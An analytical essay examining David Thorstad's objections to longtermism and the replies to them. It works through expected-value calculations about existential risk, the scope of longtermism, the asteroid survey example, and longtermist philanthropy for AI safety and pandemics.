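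If existential risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to one in a million per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000,000v, or about 16,000v. Someone who gives this version of the time of perils hypothesis 1% credence should count that as 160v, 1,600 times what the cut is worth on the Simple Model. At a credence of one in 100,000, the hypothesis adds only 0.16v.

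The same numbers raise the value of the £10,000 donation to AI safety, which was worth five lives on the Simple Model. At 1% credence, it is worth about 8,000 lives, close to the 10,000 that Greaves and colleagues first calculated. At a credence of one in 100,000, it is worth about 13 lives, while the best short-term charities would save about four with the same money. Yetter-Chappell is therefore right that Thorstad needs to do more than show that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false".

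A reader of Yetter-Chappell's post objected that expecting a long future also requires overconfidence, because it commits people to a tiny risk in each later century. He withdrew the objection when he calculated that risk could decline gradually, to about 1/N in the Nth century, and still give humanity an infinite expected future. But the expected future is infinite only if time is unlimited. If the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, and so on, a billion years is worth only about 58v in expectation, and cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 1.5v. Unless later centuries are worth much more than this one, risk must fall faster than this for the future to have astronomical value.

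In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that, if we avert one catastrophe, nothing else kills us before we get there. Together these make reducing risk a hundred times less valuable, but a factor of a hundred hardly matters against Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² people. A commenter on the post observed that the case for reducing risk now needs extra premises, including that a dangerous technology could eliminate all other dangers. People who don't expect superintelligence will not accept those premises.

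Thorstad answered both writers on 26 December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. The gambit is to give a bold claim a modest probability without much new evidence, then rely on the size of the stakes to make the claim important. He objects that anyone can invent high-stakes scenarios, such as everyone in the future being tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, or a dictator named Carol torturing all living things. He argues that nobody should give these a 1% chance. There are countless incompatible stories about the far future, so most of them must have tiny probabilities.

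Thorstad then breaks the time of perils hypothesis into four claims: risk is now 10 to 20% per century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and it will stay low for a million or a billion years. He does not find it obvious that all four together deserve a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵. But pessimists already accept the first claim, and Thorstad grants it for the sake of argument. The other three may also be related. If a benign AI gained permanent control, for example, it might make risk fall quickly, fall far and stay low. We therefore can't estimate the probability of all four claims by treating each as unlikely and independent of the others.

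Thorstad's broader strategy, which he calls "shedding zeroes", is to raise many objections that each reduce the value of longtermist projects by some orders of magnitude. If longtermists reply to each objection only that it has a 1% chance of being mistaken, the value loses two zeroes each time. In the worked example, 16,000v falls to 160v after one such reply, 1.6v after two and 0.016v after three. The strategy works well against estimates of that size but less well against Bostrom's, since a dozen such replies would take only 24 zeroes off 10⁵². To counter that estimate, Thorstad also has to show that so large a population is extremely unlikely.

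He adds that repeated long shots are a problem for longtermists who want to avoid fanaticism, the willingness to let tiny chances of enormous gains outweigh everything else. The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes ignoring probabilities below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Thorstad thinks the best-case scenarios for reducing existential risk can fall below that threshold once doubts about the time of perils, decision theory and morality are multiplied together, even though reducing existential risk seems well above it at first.

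Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments on Thorstad's post that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was explaining how expected value works, and had used 1% as an illustration for readers with similar views, not as a figure everyone must accept. He also finds the carol scenarios far less credible than the time of perils. He has a good case that he was misread, since his post is mostly about the mistake of relying on a single best-guess model. Thorstad responded that he leaves probabilities out of his academic papers because the arguments in them don't justify a particular number, and readers can judge for themselves. Yetter-Chappell hasn't tried to derive a number either, though he finds plausible the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that humanity could reach lasting safety if it survives the next few centuries.

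## How many decisions does longtermism govern?

Reducing existential risk could be as valuable as longtermists say, and the best use of a foundation's money, without having any bearing on which school a council should repair. Thorstad's "scope question" is how many decisions longtermism is true of. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend it only for the decisions they consider most important: how a society or an individual should spend money when free to support any cause, and which career to choose. The philosopher Nick Beckstead extends the view to choices within global health, and Owen Cotton-Barratt even to what people should talk about at dinner. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues for a much narrower range.

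### Options that swamp all others

Thorstad divides the value of an option into a short-term part, S, and a long-term part, L, and measures each as a change from a baseline such as doing nothing. An option is longtermist if its expected long-term benefit is close to the highest available. He suggests at least 90% of the highest. It is a swamping option if

E[ΔL_o] > max |E[ΔS_o′]|

where o is the option in question and o′ stands for each option in turn. In words, its expected long-term benefit is larger than the expected short-term effect, good or bad, of anything the person could do. Swamping ASL is true of a decision when the best option is both longtermist and swamping.

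Suppose a government has to choose between two grants. The first is expected to save 100 lives soon and 50 in the far future, and the second 10 soon and 52 in the far future. The first grant is best overall and near-best for the far future, so ASL is true of this decision. But a government that ignored the far future would have chosen the same grant. According to the convergence thesis, this happens often. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, thinks that promoting economic growth is among the best things we can do for both the near and the distant future.

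Thorstad leaves the convergence thesis open and argues only against swamping ASL. He focuses on swamping ASL because the main arguments for longtermism rely on it, it would change people's priorities most, and the argument from what is best to what we ought to do works only if the differences in value are very large. In a talk on the first version of the paper, he added that convergence is very hard to assess in general.

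In that talk he defended a "rarity thesis", which holds that the vast majority of options people face are not swamping longtermist options. He supported it with two arguments, rapid diminution and washing out, and then used it to argue that people who know of only a few options will seldom know of a swamping one. Later he dropped the name and listed rapid diminution, washing out and option unawareness as three scope-limiting factors. His conclusion also became stronger. In the talk Thorstad said that his argument did not apply to a philanthropist free to support any cause, and that this was why he did not call himself a sceptic about longtermism. In the accepted manuscript, he applies the three factors to work on AI and engineered pandemics, which many such philanthropists fund.

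### How quickly large effects become unlikely

Large effects are usually less likely than small ones, and how much they add to expected value depends on how much less likely they are. Rapid diminution is the case in which probability falls faster than size grows. For example, if each tenfold increase in the size of an effect makes it a hundred times less likely, effects at each scale add only a tenth as much to expected value as those at the scale below, and astronomical effects add almost nothing. If a tenfold increase made an effect only five times less likely, each scale would add twice as much as the one below, and the largest effects would dominate.

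Thorstad illustrates it with a normal distribution, or bell curve. If an action saves ten lives on average, with a standard deviation of 20, then an outcome ten standard deviations above the average saves only 210 lives, and anything larger is too unlikely to matter. He does not claim that far-future effects follow a bell curve. He turns to persistence studies for evidence that large, lasting effects are rare. In this field, economists and other social scientists look for historical events with lasting effects.

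American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later researchers found no statistically significant differences between the most and least bombed areas in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Other researchers have found effects that may have lasted much longer. The plough may have increased the division of labour between men and women, and the African slave trade may have reduced trust and income in the regions it hit hardest. Thorstad replies that such findings are few and that many are disputed. He also points out that the short-term effects were of comparable importance. The slave trade, for example, killed and enslaved millions of people, which shows why it mattered even without considering its effects on trust today.

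In the forum thread *is there actually a standard or convincing response to david*, a critic objects that a city can regain its old population and still be permanently behind where it would have been. If bombing set Hiroshima's growth back ten years, most of the loss could still lie in the future. This is a good objection to the Hiroshima figure, but it is weaker against the comparisons between bombed and unbombed areas, where a lasting setback should show up as a difference.

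A more serious limitation is that persistence studies can only examine societies that survived. They provide evidence about whether wars, technologies and institutions have lasting effects, but not about extinction, which is permanent by definition. Thorstad accepts that preventing extinction could have lasting effects, and that some other actions have a real chance of changing the distant future far more than the present, so he needs a further argument.

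### Good and bad effects that cancel

An action that might improve the far future might also make it worse. Thorstad imagines a driver who is as likely to crash into the future founder of a world government as into her chief opponent. When possible gains and losses of similar size are about equally likely, they mostly cancel in the calculation of expected value, an effect called washing out.

Thorstad thinks an option's possible long-term gains and losses often roughly cancel out in expectation, partly because we know so little about the far future. On a popular view about probability, someone who knows nothing about an option's long-term value should treat gains and losses of any given size as equally likely. Evidence about the far future is usually weak, so it should not move anyone far from that starting point.

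Unreliable forecasts have a similar effect, which Thorstad expresses with a model from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Before seeing a forecast, we think the action's value is normally distributed around zero with variance σ²_U. The forecast equals the true value plus a random error with variance σ²_ε. If the forecast is s, our best estimate of the value should be Ds, where

D = 1/(1 + σ²_ε/σ²_U)

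If the error variance equals the prior variance, D is one half. If it is 99 times as large, D is 0.01, and a forecast that an action will save 1,000 lives should count as a forecast of ten. But someone who thinks from the start that the action might have enormous effects has a large prior variance, σ²_U, which brings D back towards 1 for a given error variance. The formula therefore supports heavy discounting only if forecasting errors are large compared with the effects we already thought possible.

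Thorstad gives three reasons for thinking that the errors in long-term forecasts are large. First, researchers have tested few forecasts even 20 or 30 years ahead, with mixed results. He and a research assistant found no credible reviews of forecasts over a century or more outside a few scientific fields. Second, most economists and risk analysts refuse to make such forecasts. Third, value depends on many things at once. It may be possible to predict how many malaria deaths a bednet programme will prevent, but the nets also affect population, growth and what governments spend on health. Even in hindsight, it is hard to say whether the Roman sacking of Carthage was good or bad for us.

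These are strong reasons to doubt detailed forecasts, but when the stakes are high enough, cancellation has to be almost complete to make an action's expected value small. Suppose an action has a one in a billion chance of deciding whether 10¹³ people will ever live, and that if it does, they are 50.5% likely to live and 49.5% likely not to. Washing out removes 99% of the value, but the action is still worth 100 lives in expectation. Thorstad acknowledges that neither washing out nor rapid diminution is enough on its own.

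### Options nobody has thought of

Suppose attackers chase you down an alley and you wonder whether to turn left, turn right or fight. You run past a weak pipe that you could break to spray them with steam, but the idea doesn't occur to you. Many decision theorists would say you did nothing wrong, because a rational person chooses among the options she is aware of.

A shorter list of options is less likely to include a swamping longtermist option. If one option in a thousand were of this kind, a random list of six would include one about 0.6% of the time, while a random list of 10,000 almost certainly would.

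Thorstad applies this to childhood blindness. Beckstead suggested that the main benefit of preventing it might be long-term, because the children could speed up their country's development. Thorstad thinks this is false for most individual children, but he allows that there might be seventeen children somewhere whose treatment on particular days would greatly improve the course of history. If a donor with $5,000 could choose any physically possible course of treatment, she could choose to treat those seventeen on those days. But a real donor chooses between perhaps half a dozen well-known charities, and the best of these is probably best because it prevents blindness, not because of its long-term effects.

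Greaves and MacAskill answer this by proposing to pay for research into better options. Thorstad accepts this answer for extinction, a problem big enough to justify spending trillions of dollars. But within a narrower cause, the search can cost more than it is worth. For example, treating everyone in the world who has parasitic worms would cost billions, so it makes little sense to study millions of regions to find the one where treatment would most improve the distant future.

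Thorstad's definition of a swamping option also slightly favours his argument. He compares an option's long-term benefit with the short-term effects of every option, including those the chooser has never thought of, but only a known option can count as the best. An undiscovered way of doing enormous short-term good could therefore make swamping ASL false, but an undiscovered way of improving the far future could not make it true.

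### The asteroid survey

Thorstad's example of a case that favours longtermism is the Space Guard Survey, a set of projects that the United States Congress funded from the 1990s to track asteroids and comets near Earth. For about $70 million, it mapped roughly 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. The three factors hardly apply to it, because survival can last for a very long time, astronomers have an excellent forecasting record, and Congress already knew of a workable plan. Most of the benefit also comes in one way, by lowering the chance of extinction, whereas treating people for worms could affect the far future in countless ways, good and bad.

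Thorstad calculates that the survey saved future lives for about $7 each. He assumes 10¹³ future lives, one large impact every 6,000 centuries, and a one in a million chance that an undetected impact this century would cause extinction. The result should be:

10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,667 lives

At $70 million, that is $42,000 per life, about ten times what Greaves and MacAskill estimate for saving a life with antimalarial bednets. The $7 figure follows only if one leaves out the probability of an impact and so counts ten million lives. Thorstad's earlier working paper has the same inputs and the same $7. In the accepted manuscript, he says in a footnote that he multiplied by the probability of an impact, but the figure is still $7. He adds that the cost would be $7,000 if warning had only a one in a thousand chance of saving us, but the correct figure is $42 million.

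The mistake matters only if the future is fairly small, as the calculation shows when repeated with some of the population estimates that Greaves and MacAskill give:

| Future lives | Scenario | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Thorstad's lowest estimate | $42,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | Humanity stays on Earth for a million years | $4,200 |
| 10¹⁸ | The same, with digital people | $0.42 |
| 10²⁷ | Humanity settles the Solar System | Less than a billionth of a dollar |

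All these figures assume that a warning would certainly prevent extinction. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, gives a warning only a one in 20 chance of working, but his estimate of the extinction risk is 40 times Thorstad's. With 10¹⁴ future lives and a total cost of $70 million, his assumptions imply a cost of about $2,100 per life. He thinks spending to date is nearer $600 million, which raises the cost to $18,000 per life.

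Newberry also estimates how many people would die in smaller impacts that would not end humanity. If we count only those deaths, the original $70 million saved lives for about $3,700 each, close to the cost of saving a life with bednets. So Congress had a respectable reason to fund the survey even if it ignored the distant future.

The example depends much more on Thorstad's other argument. If existential risk stays at 20% per century and ten billion people live in each century, the expected future contains 40 billion lives. With his inputs, the survey would then save fewer than seven of those lives, at more than $10 million each. Thorstad notes that other existential risks might substantially reduce the estimate, but sets this aside for the sake of argument. His best example of a swamping option therefore works only if existential risk is low or will soon fall.

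### Engineered pandemics and AI

Longtermists spend far more effort on AI and engineered pandemics than on asteroids, and Thorstad thinks all three factors may affect this work. He begins with a dilemma closely related to what Amanda Askell and Sven Neth call the optimism-pessimism dilemma. If existential risk is high, preventing one catastrophe achieves less, because another is likely to follow. If the risk is low, catastrophes are hard to identify and prevent.

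The argument about high risk fails if the danger is brief, and the argument about low risk is even weaker. A low overall risk means there is less to prevent, but it does not show that prevention is difficult. Asteroids, for example, pose a very small risk, and astronomers have found nearly all the large ones. Thorstad would need separate evidence that the risks from AI and engineered pandemics are hard to reduce.

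Thorstad draws an example from AI. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful about safety. Many longtermists later doubted that the company was a strong advocate for safety, and in late 2023 the longtermists on its board lost their seats after a dispute with its leadership. Thorstad takes this as a sign that even wealthy donors can hardly steer such large industries. But he also uses OpenAI as an example of washing out, since the money may have helped a company that will build dangerous AI. If it did, the donors had a large, harmful effect. The episode is better evidence that people cannot tell whether such projects will help or harm than that the projects make little difference.

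Washing out is probably his strongest objection to work on AI. His other example is lobbying for limits on exports of computer chips to China, which may have worsened relations between the two most powerful countries. The objection has less force against some work on pandemics. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point to a proposal to bring every country's health system up to minimum international standards, so that doctors could detect an outbreak wherever it began. This would have large benefits now, and it is hard to see how it would make extinction more likely.

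Thorstad's appeal to option unawareness is less convincing here. He says that many critics doubt both the risks and the proposed remedies, and so think nobody has identified a swamping option. But a critic who has heard of AI safety research and thinks it ineffective is aware of the option and doubts its value. Thorstad has already covered the reasons for that doubt under the other two factors.

### Where to give a dollar

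The critic in the forum thread thinks Greaves and MacAskill had answered Thorstad before he wrote. Like him, they use asteroid monitoring as an example, and anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to a group that does this work. If the donation does more than twice as much long-term good as the best short-term charity does in the near future, long-term effects determine the best option in every such decision. This holds even though most actions have unpredictable effects, because one good option is enough.

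Other participants replied that longtermists mostly fund work on AI, so a defence based on asteroids doesn't support what they do. This is a fair complaint about the movement's priorities, but it doesn't answer the argument, which is only about how many decisions have a best option of this kind. Thorstad accepted much the same conclusion in his talk.

The premise about asteroids needs more support today than it did in the 1990s, since astronomers have already found most of the dangerous ones. Newberry estimates that removing the remaining extinction risk from asteroids would cost just under $1,800 per life if humanity stays on Earth. This estimate leaves out the one in 20 chance that a warning would work, which he included in his estimate for past spending. Including it raises the cost to about $36,000 per life, far more than bednets. For monitoring to be twice as good as bednets, a donor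 would have to give some weight to a much larger future, though a two in a trillion chance that 10²⁷ people will live across the Solar System would be enough. Whether so small a probability should decide the matter is part of the earlier dispute about long shots.

### Breakfast and astronomical stakes

Outside philanthropy, decision-makers often have no longtermist option. A transport minister cannot give the bus budget to AI safety researchers, because officials or the courts would stop it. Greaves and Tarsney therefore think that the standard argument establishes only "minimal longtermism", the view that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct far more resources towards reducing technological existential risks. "Expansive longtermism" is the view that far-future effects determine which option is best in nearly every decision, that there are many different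 ways to improve the far future, and that this would remain true even after a huge shift of resources towards that goal.

One argument for the expansive view is that ordinary choices affect how much money goes to reducing existential risk. Thorstad's example is someone who eats a cheaper breakfast cereal and donates the savings. He suggests that longtermism would govern such choices only if reducing existential risk were astronomically better than anything else. That seems wrong for people who will actually donate the savings. If work on preventing extinction is even slightly better than bednets, a dollar given to it does more expected good than any short-term use of that dollar, including buying a tastier cereal.

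Most people would not donate the difference, so their breakfasts affect the far future only indirectly. Greaves and Tarsney describe a "many levers" argument that almost everything we do slightly affects economic growth, education, social norms or something else that could matter in the long run, and that the good and bad effects probably don't cancel exactly. For example, a nutritious breakfast might make someone more productive at work.

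Whether such faint effects matter depends on how valuable it is to reduce existential risk. Suppose a choice indirectly moves a millionth of a dollar into reducing that risk, and that bednets save a life for $4,000. If reducing risk does 100 times as much good per dollar as bednets, the choice is worth about 40 seconds of someone's life, and the taste of breakfast could easily matter more. If it does a trillion times as much good, the choice is worth 250 lives. Thorstad's case that reducing risk has a lower value therefore matters here too, though a longtermist who expects a short time of perils can resist it.

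The same uncertainty affects how much a society should spend on existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney use a simple model with diminishing returns to calculate the ideal budget. If extra spending is now ten times as valuable as giving money to the world's poorest people, the ideal budget is less than 1% of world output. If it is 10,000 times as valuable, the ideal budget is about 71%. Greaves and Tarsney know longtermists who hold each view. They consider the arguments for extending longtermism to everyday choices "suggestive but inconclusive".
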